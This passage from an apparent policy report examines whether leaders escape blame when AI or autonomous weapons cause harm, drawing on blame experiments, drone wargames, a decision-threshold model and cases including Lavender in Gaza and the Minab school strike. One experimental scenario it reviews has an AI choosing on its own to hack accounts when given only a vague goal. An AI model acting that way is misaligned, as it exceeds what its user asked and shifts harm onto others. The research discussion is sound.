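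Participants who gave reasons in an earlier experiment with the same scenario often mentioned intention and foreseeability. The ratings followed the same pattern. Participants rated the human's ability to foresee the outcome at 81 out of 100 when the human had asked for the hacking, and at 42.3 when the AI had chosen it. A leader's protection from blame would therefore depend on what others learn about what she knew. If an inquiry found a memo warning her that the software had been trained only in cities, her vague instruction would look less innocent.

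Research that didn't involve AI points in the same direction. Inkstick, an online magazine about security, describes Roblin's dissertation, which reports six survey experiments on civilian deaths that were intentional, foreseeable or accidental. Support for using force was lower when the deaths were less clearly accidental. The experiments measured support for military action, and people can turn against an operation without blaming the head of government. But a leader who wants to keep public support has a reason to describe the farm workers' deaths as an unforeseeable software error, and her opponents have a reason to look for the memo.

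### Whether a human would take more of the blame

A machine may shield a leader from blame less than a person would if the leader's orders are explicit. Carro and Lagnado compare their results with earlier research in which one human told another to do something wrong, and people generally saw the person who carried out the act as its main cause. In their own study, when an AI carried out an explicit order, people saw the human who gave it as the main cause. Carro and Lagnado think people may have assumed that the AI was under human control, whereas a human could have deviated from the instructions.

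By this reasoning, the prime minister would be blamed less if he had used a human pilot. The public could ask the pilot why he fired on trucks full of farm workers, and the pilot could not say he was designed to do it. This comparison draws on two separate studies with different scenarios, so it is suggestive at best. But Carro and Lagnado also reversed the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and the human hacked the accounts. Participants judged the human to be more of a cause than the AI in both versions.

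They also added the AI's developer to the story. Participants saw the developer as a strong cause of the harm, despite its distance from it, and saw the user as less of a cause than before. They did not see the AI as any less of a cause. A prime minister who bought her aircraft from a private company could therefore blame the company. Shifting blame would be harder if a government laboratory had built them, or if her ministers had overruled the company's advice about where to use them.

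*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) compared how responsible people hold a human who works with an AI and a human who works with another human. Its four studies described imaginary bank lending teams that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminatory loan rejections, without revealing which team member had caused it. Participants rated the human's responsibility on a 100-point scale, sometimes imagining themselves in that role and sometimes judging someone else.

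In every study, participants assigned more responsibility to a human with an AI partner than to a human with a human partner. The smallest difference was 7 points (47.8 against 40.8) and the largest was 14 (65.6 against 51.4). The differences ranged from 0.24 to 0.71 standard deviations, which is small to fairly large by the usual conventions. The effect was about as strong for a minor filing error as for falsified records, and it appeared even when participants rated their own responsibility.

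Nyilasy and colleagues tested several explanations for why people held the human more responsible. The best explanation was that people saw the AI as less autonomous. They thought it worked within limits other people had set, which left the human as the one who could have questioned or overridden it. Feeling that AI threatened their self-worth did not explain the result, and neither did believing that AI lacked a mind.

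If the public thought about governments in the same way, acting through AI would increase the blame a leader receives, and the second premise would be false. There are good reasons to be cautious, though. Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister the studies, so they had not publicly committed to their methods and predictions beforehand. All four studies also used one kind of workplace, in which a clerk checks loans alongside a computer, whereas a prime minister has authority over the AI system she uses.

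These results seem to conflict with the finding of Feier, Gogoll and Uhl that people escape punishment more easily when they act through a machine. Differences in what the observers knew may explain part of the conflict. In the lending scenarios, observers did not know which partner had made the mistake and guessed that the human was in charge. When Carro and Lagnado told participants that the AI had chosen the method, participants blamed the AI more. A leader may therefore face the most blame in the days after a disaster, when the public knows only that her government used AI. She may face less if an inquiry later finds that the software made an error nobody could have expected, but the inquiry could just as easily find that her staff ignored a warning.

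Other research cited by Carro and Lagnado is also mixed. In studies of autonomous vehicles, people blamed humans less than the system. In health care, they judged humans and AI about equally. In an agricultural example, they blamed a robot less than a human or a company that made the same decision. Blame in war may follow its own pattern, so results about bank loans and crops are weak evidence about it.

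### Blame for choosing a machine

A leader might also be blamed simply for using an autonomous weapon. *Algorithmic Aversion?* reports a June 2022 survey experiment in which 999 Americans read about a UN-backed force fighting Boko Haram, an Islamist insurgent group, in Nigeria. The force's commander could attack a suspected training camp in a village with either a drone whose human pilot chose the target or an autonomous drone that chose its own. Among participants given no information about accuracy, only 7 per cent preferred the autonomous drone.

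Other participants learned how likely each drone was to mistake civilians for insurgents. When the risks were equal, their odds of choosing the autonomous drone were about twice as high as in the group without this information. When the piloted drone was modestly more likely to make a mistake, the odds were about ten times as high as when the risks were equal. Increasing the autonomous drone's advantage further made no significant difference, and some people still refused to choose it.

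The researchers also tested whether people would be more willing to choose the autonomous drone if officers were accountable for mistakes. They told one group that the risks were equal, that officers in the chain of command had to minimise them, and that these officers would face consequences if the strike unlawfully killed civilians. This group was no more likely to choose the autonomous drone than people told only that the risks were equal. Participants also rarely mentioned responsibility when they explained their choices.

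In a separate survey of 1,037 Americans, 57 per cent thought it would be harder to assign legal accountability for civilian deaths caused by an autonomous drone than by a piloted one, and 55 per cent said the same about moral responsibility. These beliefs did not predict which drone respondents preferred.

Much of the public expects that it will be difficult to hold anyone to account for an autonomous weapon's mistakes, and this expectation doesn't seem to change which weapons people will accept. Both results could comfort a cynical leader, but the expectation is a prediction about courts and inquiries, and someone who expects an inquiry to fail may be angrier with the government for that reason.

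The public's view of accuracy is more threatening to her. In another sample of 300 Americans, people put the risk of misidentifying a target at about 55 per cent for the autonomous drone and 37 per cent for the piloted one. If voters already believe that such weapons usually misidentify their targets, she will struggle to persuade them that the farm workers' deaths were a freak accident. If she could show that the aircraft made fewer mistakes than pilots did, her best defence would be that she had chosen the safer weapon, and the experiment suggests that many people would have made the same choice.

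Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* summarises a 2026 follow-up study in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana, Marek Vranka and Anja Dahlmann varied the risk of hitting the wrong target and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Information about risk changed people's views in similar ways in all four countries, and the kind of enemy made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were more supportive of autonomous weapons overall.

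The finding that the enemy made no difference matters for a dispute between governments, like the one over the convoy, because most earlier experiments had used terrorist targets. It suggests that a leader who pointed to a rival state's aggression would find neither more nor less tolerance for autonomous weapons. But the participants were judging whether to use a weapon, not reacting to a named leader whose weapon had already killed people. The nine-country survey in *Beyond Killer Robots* also measured support rather than blame, though it found that fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use of military AI in every country.

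### Blame at the top

These experiments compared machines with different things, and they judged different people.

| Research | Whom participants judged | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Bartling and Fischbacher | Players who delegated, and their agents | Choosing in person and delegating to a person |
| Feier, Gogoll and Uhl | People who delegated | Delegating to a machine and to a person |
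| Zwald and colleagues | Drone operators | More and less autonomous machines |
| McManus and colleagues | Soldiers, drivers and others | Acting in person and using an autonomous machine |
| Carro and Lagnado | Users, AI systems and developers | Specific orders, vague goals and no orders |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | Members of a lending team | An AI partner and a human partner |
| *Algorithmic Aversion?* | Nobody, since participants chose a weapon | Different risks, with and without accountable officers |

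None of these studies measured blame for a head of government. The people who delegated in the laboratory games and Carro and Lagnado's users are closest to that position, because they started something and left the rest to others. The drone operators are furthest from it in rank, although their setting is the most military.

In a direct test, researchers would tell participants that a prime minister had ordered a strike that killed civilians by mistake. They would randomly vary whether human pilots or autonomous aircraft carried it out, and whether human analysts or software had recommended it. Participants would rate how much blame the prime minister, the officers and the manufacturer deserved, and say whether they would still vote for the prime minister. The researchers would also need to vary what she knew about the risks, since foreseeability mattered so much in the hacking scenario.

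Party loyalty would complicate the results. People who read about an unnamed drone operator have no prior opinion of him, but most citizens already have one of their prime minister. Her supporters might blame a software failure, while her opponents would say that she let a computer start a war. AI could then change people's arguments without changing how many want her to resign.

She also has more influence than an operator over the account of what happened. Her office can classify the logs, choose who leads the inquiry and decide when to publish its findings. Moral car washing requires this kind of power, which a junior officer lacks. These experiments gave participants an agreed account, so they could not test what happens when the person at risk of blame helps to write it. If leaders do escape blame after AI failures, their control of information may explain this more than the public's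 attitude to machines does, and they would have the same control after a pilot's mistake.

The neighbouring state's government has no reason to accept that the aircraft was at fault, and as Deeks suggested, it may find a machine's error harder to forgive. The prime minister could keep most of her support at home and still face a mobilised army because foreign leaders blamed her personally.

The argument also depends on what a leader expects before she acts. The Australian Army Research Centre describes the fear that soldiers who can blame their technology when something goes wrong will have less incentive to prevent it. That incentive weakens as soon as they believe they can pass on the blame, even if they are mistaken. A prime minister who wrongly expected the public to blame the machine would be punished eventually, but only after she had ordered the strike with too little fear of the consequences.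 Bartling and Fischbacher's players seemed to expect that delegating would protect them, since avoiding punishment was one of their main reasons for doing it. The people in these experiments were students, online volunteers and members of the public, so research on politicians is needed to learn whether heads of government expect the same protection from a machine.

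## Whether a lower personal cost leads to riskier confrontations

Immanuel Kant thought that rulers go to war lightly when they lose nothing by it. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795) he wrote that citizens who must consent to a war will hesitate, because they will have to fight it, pay for it and repair the damage. But a ruler who treats the state as his property gives up none of his banquets, hunts or palaces, so he can go to war for trivial reasons and leave his diplomats to justify it.

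The argument about AI applies a version of this to leaders who do answer to citizens. Suppose the prime minister in the border dispute feels less responsible for what her aircraft do and expects the public to blame the software. She will take greater risks only if conscience and fear of blame had been holding her back.

### The odds a leader needs

The personal deterrent from the start of the argument, *p* × (*F* + *B*), leaves out what a leader hopes to gain and what her country stands to lose. Let *b* be the value she puts on success and *N* the cost to her country if the confrontation fails, such as lost territory or trade. The total cost of failure is then *X* = *N* + *F* + *B*. If *q* is the chance of success, which is 1 − *p*, she can expect to gain *qb* and to lose (1 − *q*)*X*. She acts if

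*qb* > (1 − *q*)*X*

which is the same as

*q* > *X* / (*b* + *X*)

The right-hand side is her threshold, the chance of success she needs before she will act. If *b* is 10, *N* is 5, *F* is 5 and *B* is 10, then *X* is 20 and she needs a 67 per cent chance of success. If acting through AI halves both her guilt and the blame she expects, *X* falls to 12.5 and the threshold to 56 per cent. If AI halves her guilt but raises the blame by half, because voters are angry that she used a machine, *X* is 22.5 and she needs 69 per cent. She would then be slightly more cautious than without AI, although she feels half as responsible. Like the earlier ones, these numbers are invented.

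If the chance of success she requires falls from 67 to 56 per cent, her decision changes only when her own estimate is between those two figures. She would act in either case if she estimated 80 per cent, and in neither if she estimated 40 per cent. The number of additional confrontations therefore depends on how many disputes are in that narrow range, which nobody has measured.

An overconfident forecast could have the same effect. If the true chance of success is 60 per cent, a leader with the lower threshold will strike, and so will a leader with the higher threshold whose software estimates the chance at 70 per cent.

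Guilt and blame also matter less as the rival becomes more dangerous. If the neighbour could do ten times as much damage, so that *N* is 50, the prime minister needs an 87 per cent chance of success. Halving her guilt and blame lowers this only to 85 per cent. A leader who fears a ruinous war will be cautious even if she feels little guilt, so a moral buffer should matter most in disputes with weak opponents.

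Sterbenz and Trager (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, reach a similar conclusion about states. They model a state as ready to fight if *pv* − *c* > 0, where *p* is its chance of winning (not the *p* in the deterrent), *v* is the value of what is in dispute and *c* is the cost of the war. They argue that autonomous weapons lower *c* by reducing lives lost, money spent and political damage to leaders. The United States carried out 568 drone strikes between 2002 and 2015 without losing a pilot. But *c* stays high if the enemy can still do heavy damage at home. Sterbenz and Trager therefore expect autonomous weapons to change little between states of similar strength and much more when a strong state faces a weak one. Their argument is theoretical, and the drone strikes they mention mostly hit militants who couldn't strike back at American cities.

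In their formula a state bears *c* whether it wins or loses, whereas the leader in the threshold model bears *X* only if she fails. The first suits the loss of soldiers, who die in victories too, and the second suits blame, which mostly follows failure. A leader who faces both costs needs a chance of success above (*X* + *c*) / (*b* + *X*). If the deaths of her own soldiers add a cost of 2 whether she succeeds or fails, the prime minister's threshold rises from 67 to 73 per cent. Sending aircraft without pilots would bring it back to 67 per cent, even if she expected the same guilt and blame for a failure.

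### Soldiers' lives and the leader's blame

Most research on whether unmanned weapons make force more tempting is about *c*, the lives of a country's own soldiers. Voters punish leaders for dead soldiers, so a weapon that spares soldiers also spares the leader some blame, because there is less harm to blame her for. The argument about AI is instead that people will blame her less for the same harm. In the border dispute, the nineteen dead were all on the other side, and they might also have died in a strike by human pilots.

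Most military drones have a remote pilot who chooses or confirms each target. The public can therefore blame a person, and the leader can't easily tell herself that the machine decided. Studies of these drones can show whether leaders and citizens accept more risk when they have less to lose by using force, but they provide little evidence about what happens when responsibility seems to pass to a machine.

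Sarah Kreps and John Kaag argued that drones create a moral hazard, a term from insurance, where people may take less care when someone else will pay for their losses. In their view, drones shift the burden of war onto foreign civilians and make fighting look nearly free to the country that uses them. They thought this would affect officials as well as citizens.

In one experiment in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (Walsh and Schulzke, 2018), a representative sample of American citizens read a news story about a planned attack on terrorist compounds by drones, crewed aircraft or ground troops. Participants thought the attack about equally likely to succeed in all three versions. Walsh and Schulzke concluded that drones raise support for force mainly because they protect American personnel.

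Walsh and Schulzke then tested for the moral hazard with just under 1,150 people recruited online. Participants read about a plan to help Iraqi troops hold a strategically important bridge against militants. In some versions the secretary of defense called the decision easy, because alternatives such as dropping weapons to the Iraqis were unlikely to work, and in others he called it difficult, because the alternatives were likely to work. Walsh and Schulzke reasoned that if drones created a moral hazard, people who read about a drone strike would hardly care whether there was a good alternative.

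Participants who knew of a good alternative were between 10 and 20 per cent less likely to support the attack, and the effect was of similar size for drones and ground troops. It was weakest for crewed aircraft, which are safer than ground troops but riskier than drones, whereas the moral hazard argument implies that it should weaken steadily as the danger to American forces falls.

This counts against the idea that drones make people careless about force, but the test was strict. In the threshold model, a person can become more willing to attack when the cost falls and still prefer an alternative that works. Walsh and Schulzke themselves explain their results by arguing that drones make people more willing to support force because no American pilot can die.

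Even that may be too strong. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, suspected that participants who read about a drone strike might imagine a more dangerous situation than the story described, because leaders may choose drones when ground troops would be in unusual danger. McDonald and Walsh repeated the earlier design in three experiments, but led participants to believe that the weather had decided whether drones or troops would attack. Support for the attack then did not differ between drones and troops. Walsh had also worked on the earlier study, and so had reason to defend its finding.

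The same problem would affect the direct test of blame described earlier, in which participants read about a prime minister's mistaken strike. If they were told that she had sent autonomous aircraft, they might assume the mission was too dangerous for pilots and forgive her for that reason. The researchers would have to give an innocent explanation for the choice, as McDonald and Walsh did with the weather.

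### What officers would launch

Critics who say that drones make war more likely often treat several decisions as one. Horowitz, Scharre and FitzGerald (2017), in *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force*, separated three of them in a survey for the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank. They asked experts and members of the public about sending an aircraft into a contested area, shooting down another country's aircraft there, and escalating after losing one's own. Half the respondents read about drones and half about crewed aircraft. A state might well send drones more readily than pilots and also be slower to retaliate if it lost a drone.

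Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist who had served in the US Air Force, found signs of both in *Remote Controlled Restraint* (2019). He began with the decision to send forces, asking 78 American officers to imagine that a rival state, which had previously threatened to use chemical weapons on its neighbours, had started to develop them. The United States planned to destroy the factory with special operations troops, a crewed bomber or drones. He told all the officers that the American force had a 50 per cent chance of being attacked and that the mission had a moderate chance of success. They then said whether they would advise launching it.

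Lin-Greenberg asked 303 members of the public a similar question. In another experiment, he asked 1,609 people how much they approved of the plan, telling some that success was likely and others that it was unlikely.

| Force | Officers who would launch | Public who would launch | Public approval if success is likely | Public approval if success is unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground troops | 8% | 61% | 53% | 16% |
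| Crewed bomber | 31% | 52% | 61% | 20% |
| Drone | 63% | 57% | 77% | 40% |

The difference among officers is large, but each group had only about 26 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain. A third of the officers who read about drones cited the low risk to American forces as a reason for their choice. One major noted that the country would lose no lives, "at least until the enemy state responds". More than a third of the drone group still refused to launch. Some doubted that drones could destroy the factory, and others feared that a failed attack would provoke the rival into using the weapons the attack was meant to destroy.

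In the smaller public sample, the type of force made no significant difference. In the larger one, people approved of drones the most, but the odds of success mattered more. They approved less of a drone mission that would probably fail than of a ground attack that would probably succeed. This roughly matches the threshold model, in which people who stand to lose less accept somewhat worse odds but still care about the odds.

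Only 8 per cent of officers would have sent ground troops, compared with 61 per cent of the public. Lin-Greenberg suggests that officers may be more careful because they would face the consequences if a mission failed. If he is right, this is a rare hint that answering for a result restrains people, but he did not measure what the officers feared. The gap could also arise because officers know far more about what can go wrong in a raid, or because they were advising a superior while the public was giving an opinion.

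Lin-Greenberg also ran a wargame, an exercise in which participants work through an imaginary crisis. Seven teams, made up mostly of military personnel, had to plan a reconnaissance flight along a disputed border using a crewed aircraft, a drone that gathered equally good intelligence, or both. Six teams sent only the drone, and the seventh sent both. As Lin-Greenberg points out, the exercise does not directly test whether drones lead to more missions, because every team had to fly one.

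The teams' reasons are more useful. All the teams wanted to avoid American casualties. One participant did not want to see captured troops on television, and others worried that a dead crew would push the United States into a wider conflict. A military pilot joked about not knowing whom to write to when a drone goes down, referring to the letters commanders send to dead soldiers' families. Writing such letters vividly reminds a commander of his responsibility for his own side's dead, but not for the people his side kills. The prime minister would have had no letters to write after the strike on the convoy, even if pilots had carried it out, provided they all came home.

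Lin-Greenberg also gives the real example of Iran, which had hundreds of crewed aircraft that could have spied on Pakistan but rarely entered Pakistani airspace before it built up a fleet of drones. In 2017 several of its drones crossed the border, and Pakistani fighter jets shot one down. He thinks drones may have let Iran fly missions it would not have asked pilots to fly. One country's behaviour over a few years can't show that drones caused the change, because Iran's aims may also have changed.

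### Losing a drone and losing a crew

A state that sends drones into more disputes will lose some of them, and how it responds determines whether a small incident becomes a large one. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) gave 28 people with military experience a crisis between two fictional states, Katunia and the American ally Dakastan. A Katunian missile brings down an American reconnaissance aircraft in Dakastan's airspace, and the wreckage falls in Katunia.

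Four of the seven teams learned that the aircraft was a drone. The other three learned that it had a crew of four, all of whom died. Each team had 30 minutes to draw up a response for a senior commander. All three teams that lost a crew proposed a military strike, and none of the teams that lost a drone did.

The drone teams suggested diplomatic protests, a show of force or flights further from the border. Their members joked about the loss, and one said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." But several feared that Katunia would shoot down a crewed aircraft next if the United States did nothing. The teams that lost a crew were angrier and accepted more risk. Two of them planned to send troops into Katunia to recover the bodies. Even so, they tried to choose targets that would limit Katunian casualties.

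Seven games is a small sample, but if three of the seven teams were going to propose strikes regardless of what they had lost, there was only a 1 in 35 chance that all three would be in the crewed group. Lin-Greenberg uses the games mainly to learn how people reason, and he checked the result with a survey of 158 officers. The officers chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived, so they were reacting to more than a pilot's death.

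Russia behaved in much the same way in 2015. In October Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed across its border, and Russia denied losing any aircraft. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet and the pilot died. Russia responded by bombing Turkish-backed rebels in Syria, striking a supply convoy and imposing sanctions. The two incidents differed in other ways, but the loss of a pilot would have been much harder to deny.

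Based on his research, Lin-Greenberg expects drones to make confrontations more frequent but expects few of them to escalate. The argument about leaders would then need two conclusions, a higher risk of initiation and a lower risk of escalation. But the restraint in his experiments came from the side that had lost a machine. If the neighbour had shot down the prime minister's aircraft on the way to the convoy, she would have had less reason to retaliate than if it had killed her pilots. Once the aircraft had killed nineteen farm workers, the neighbour had its own dead to avenge, whether or not the aircraft carried a pilot.

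Leaders may also feel freer to attack uncrewed vehicles. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that participants could be more willing to shoot down a drone when they expected little retaliation. He also thinks a state may run out of patience if it loses many drones, especially if it has few to spare.

All his players were Americans with military experience, and they played against a script, not a live opponent. None of them had to win an election, and he accepts that elected leaders might give more weight to public opinion, which could make them more reluctant to let an attack go unanswered.

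### Readiness to fight without a moral buffer

Autonomous weapons could make war more likely even if leaders feel as responsible as ever. *Do Robots Lure Us to War?*, a doctoral dissertation submitted in 2023 and published by RAND in 2026, uses game theory to model two major powers in a confrontation over a third country. It concludes that autonomous weapons may make war more likely by improving a state's prospects of success, lowering the economic cost of war and increasing the political benefits of fighting. None of these effects is certain, and each would give America's rivals a small additional incentive to use force against the third country.

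In the threshold model, better prospects raise *q*, lower economic costs reduce *N* and greater political benefits raise *b*. If *b* rises from 10 to 15 and nothing else changes, the prime minister's threshold falls from 67 to 57 per cent. Halving both her guilt and her blame would lower it only slightly more. So if states with autonomous weapons started more wars, that alone would not show that their leaders had shed any responsibility.

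The dissertation also examined Russian public opinion. In its scenario, robotic technology had no significant effect on support for military intervention, and moral arguments influenced support the most. This agrees with McDonald and Walsh's results for Americans. These findings are weaker evidence about the Russian government, which depends far less on public consent than the republics Kant had in mind.

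According to a RAND dissertation, the United States could deter rivals by improving its chances of winning and by making it cheaper to mobilise, since either change would make its commitments more credible. The dissertation recommends these measures over reducing the economic costs of fighting.

Sterbenz and Trager point out that a threat is easier to believe when the threatening state would lose little in the war. A strong state can therefore show a weak neighbour that it is serious by moving autonomous weapons to the border, even though they are cheap. The neighbour might then give way, so the strong state's greater readiness to fight could lead to more demands but fewer battles. The same move would be much less convincing to a rival that could do heavy damage in return. Sterbenz and Trager expect governments facing such a rival to keep using signals that involve more sacrifice, such as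 a tripwire, a small force of soldiers whose deaths would lead the public to demand war. In disputes with weak states, a tripwire will probably seem too great a sacrifice. They expect strong states to stake their reputations more often in those disputes, which they think could sometimes make conflict more likely. A leader who can no longer stop an automated nuclear launch may also make a more believable threat, but this effect depends on credibility rather than blame.

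Blame also helps make ordinary threats believable. The political scientist James Fearon argued that a public threat commits a leader, because her voters will punish her if she backs down. A prime minister who could say that software had issued the warning or raised the alert would find it easier to retreat, but her threats might also frighten the neighbour less. Less blame would then make a crisis safer once it had begun, but harder to win without fighting.

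### When blame keeps a war going

In *The Decider's Dilemma* (2011), the political scientist Sarah Croco studied how blame affects leaders who are already at war. She classed leaders as culpable if they took their country into the war or inherited it from a political ally, and found that people at home punish culpable leaders for losing but tend to spare the others. Culpable leaders therefore have a strong reason to hold out for victory, while a successor from the opposition can make peace and blame the previous government. Croco also found that culpable leaders were more likely to achieve a favourable result.

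If AI reduces the blame a leader expects, it could therefore make it easier for her to stop. Suppose the confrontation over the convoy is going badly. If the prime minister settles now, her cost is 20, the cost of failure in the earlier example. If she fights on and wins, she gains 10. If she fights on and loses, her cost is 30. The national cost and her guilt each double to 10 because many more people have died, but her blame stays at 10 because she can lose office only once.

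Let *r* be the chance of turning the war around. She fights on if 10*r* − 30(1 − *r*) is greater than −20, that is, if *r* is above 25 per cent. The same calculation with other values gives the following thresholds.

| Guilt at the first failure (*F*) | Blame (*B*) | Chance of success needed to start | Chance of success needed to fight on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 67% | 25% |
| 2.5 | 10 | 64% | 21% |
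| 5 | 5 | 60% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 5 | 56% | 25% |
| 2.5 | 15 | 69% | 19% |

Less guilt or less blame makes the leader more willing to start a confrontation. Once the fighting has begun, less guilt also makes her more willing to continue, because guilt grows with the number of dead. Less blame makes her less willing to continue, because blame has mostly reached its limit by then and she has less of it to escape by gambling on a late victory. With these numbers, halving both makes her more willing to start, but their effects on her willingness to continue cancel out.

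The prime minister in the bottom row feels little guilt but expects heavy blame, and she is the most reluctant both to begin a confrontation and to stop one. Her case is the most worrying for anyone who hopes that public anger will restrain leaders who use AI.

The result depends on blame having a limit. A leader who would lose an election after a short failure but go to prison after a long one has more to fear from fighting on. Blame would then discourage her both from starting a confrontation and from prolonging it.

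A second difficulty is that AI might not make a leader less culpable in Croco's sense. If an automated defence fired while the prime minister was asleep, she might be able to treat the first exchange as an accident, offer compensation and de-escalate, much as a new government can disown a predecessor's war. She would probably find it harder to disown a strike that she had approved. The leaders whom people spared in Croco's study had not made the decision, and everyone could see who had. Evidence is mixed on whether observers would also excuse a leader when a machine made the decision.

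Of this research, Croco's work still comes closest to studying real leaders under the threat of blame, and it gives reason to think they respond to that threat. But her findings are about how wars end, and a leader who fights on to avoid punishment had not been deterred by that threat from entering the war.

### Whether easier war is a reason to ban the weapons

Opponents of autonomous weapons often argue that governments will go to war more easily when machines replace soldiers. The roboticist Noel Sharkey pointed out that fear of returning body bags had restrained American governments since Vietnam. Heller calls the opponents' argument the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons and thinks it "almost certainly descriptively correct", but he denies that it justifies a ban.

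Heller's main objection to a ban is moral. A ban would restrain politicians by keeping soldiers in danger, and if the politicians went to war anyway, soldiers would die for the sake of a deterrent that had failed. It would also bind countries that are defending themselves. Heller asks why a state fighting for its survival, like Ukraine, should have to risk people where it could use machines.

Heller adds that the objection would rule out far more than autonomous weapons, because high-altitude bombers, drones, long-range rockets and sniper rifles also keep soldiers further from harm. If reducing the risk to soldiers is the problem, governments would have to give up most of the weapons they have developed over the past century, and he sees little chance of that.

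Heller also argues that critics count only casualties among a country's own soldiers. He cites experiments by Robert Johns and Graeme Davies in which people in two Western countries were less willing to support military action when it killed more foreign civilians, even when the civilians belonged to a different religion and when force was more likely to succeed. Heller expects autonomous weapons to become more precise than soldiers. If they do, they will make war more acceptable by sparing foreign civilians as well as a country's own soldiers. He calls this a tragedy because making war more humane is right but may also make it harder to abolish.

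McDonald and Walsh's results suggest that "almost certainly" is too confident. Americans were no more willing to support drone strikes than ground attacks when weather was the stated reason for the choice. But Lin-Greenberg's officers, who more closely resemble the people who plan operations, do fit Heller's description.

Heller's moral argument is much weaker against measures that make leaders more likely to lose office or liberty if they fail. Such measures put the burden of restraint on the person who chose the war, whereas keeping soldiers in danger puts it on people who did not. In the example, raising the prime minister's blame from 10 to 15 while her guilt stays at 5 would increase the chance of success she needs from 67 to 71 per cent, without making any soldier less safe. It would also lower the chance of success she needs to keep fighting from 25 to 22 per cent, so anyone who wants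 to deter leaders with the threat of punishment has to consider how to let them stop.

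## How leaders have answered for acts done with AI

The threat of punishment restrains a leader only if she believes someone will carry it out. By the end of 2026, officials had faced questions about several operations that reportedly involved AI. Press reports can show that an armed force used an AI system without showing that the system changed the result.

### Kabul, without an AI delegate

On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone fired a missile at a Toyota in Kabul. Analysts had followed the car for about eight hours and believed that its driver was preparing to attack the airport, where a bomb had killed 13 American service members three days earlier. The driver worked for an aid organisation, and the strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. People flew the drone, interpreted the video and approved the strike, and no public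 account describes an AI system having any part in choosing the target.

General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, at first called the strike "righteous". After journalists traced the driver's movements, the Pentagon admitted the mistake on 17 September, and General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of US Central Command, said he was fully responsible. An Air Force inspector general blamed confirmation bias and poor communication and found no breach of the laws of war. In December the Pentagon confirmed that it would punish nobody, after Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, accepted the advice of two generals, including McKenzie.

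McKenzie publicly took responsibility and then advised on whether anyone should be punished. This fits Bo's complaint that human warfare already lets people escape accountability, which limits how much more protection AI could give them. Suppose a commander has a 2 per cent chance of losing his post over a mistaken strike by human crews. Using AI could lower that chance by at most 2 percentage points, but it could raise it by much more. One strike isn't enough to establish the real figure, but the fact that nobody was punished for ten deaths suggests that it is low.

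### Suspected militants in Gaza

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* that the Israeli army had used Lavender to rate how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of militant groups. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that the system had marked up to 37,000 people early in the war, and that the army had relied on its lists after checking a sample and finding it right about 90 per cent of the time. Abraham also reported the 20-second checks that Renic discusses. The officers also said that commanders sometimes allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on one junior militant.

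On this account the software nominated people, officers approved them, and commanders decided how many errors and civilian deaths to accept. If one in ten of the 37,000 had been listed by mistake, that would be about 3,700 people. Nobody could have predicted which people would be listed wrongly, but whoever adopted the lists would have known roughly how many to expect, so Matthias's argument about unpredictable machines is little help to them.

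The army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether a person is one. It described its software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful. Outsiders can't inspect the software or the approval records, so they can't settle the disagreement.

The army replied that people were in charge of the decisions, rather than blaming a machine. It had good reason to, because the law of war expects the people who plan an attack to verify the target. An official who said that an algorithm had picked the wrong man would come close to admitting that nobody had checked.

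Some of the officers spoke differently in private. One told *The Guardian*, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." The officer was comparing the software with soldiers who had lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The remark sounds like the moral buffer that Cummings described. It could also mean that the officer trusted unemotional software more than a grieving colleague, which would be closer to automation bias. The speaker was an intelligence officer who had done the work, so the remark doesn't show how the ministers who directed the war felt.

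Israel has not publicly punished anyone for relying on Lavender. In April 2024, however, it dismissed two officers and reprimanded three others within days of drone strikes that killed seven workers from the charity World Central Kitchen. The army attributed those deaths to misidentification and breaches of its own rules. The contrast is weak evidence that relying on software protected anyone from punishment, because several of the aid workers came from countries friendly to Israel, and their governments demanded answers.

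The most serious personal consequence for Israeli leaders came from abroad, when the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants in November 2024 for Benjamin Netanyahu, the prime minister, and Yoav Gallant, his former defence minister. The court's public summary focused on starvation and the denial of aid, so the warrants give little indication of whether delegating target selection to software would protect a leader.

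### The raid on Venezuela

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the Pentagon used Claude, Anthropic's language model, in the 2026 raid to seize Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Claude's role is not public. It might have summarised documents or helped to plan the raid, and a leader would have much more reason to think that a machine had shared the decision if it had helped with the planning.

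The argument about leaders concerns decisions such as starting a confrontation with another state, and President Trump started one while his armed forces had AI to help them. But nobody has shown that Claude influenced his decision, or that he would not have launched the raid without it.

The raid succeeded, so he had no failure to explain. In December 2026 he was still boasting that "We won the war in Venezuela in one day", according to Ya Libnan's *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Hormuz* (2026). A leader who feels that a machine made the decision probably wouldn't talk this way, though people who take credit for a success may still disown a failure.

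### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg gave the fullest account of the Pentagon's internal inquiry, in a story the Los Angeles Times ran as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). They described an accumulation of small failures.

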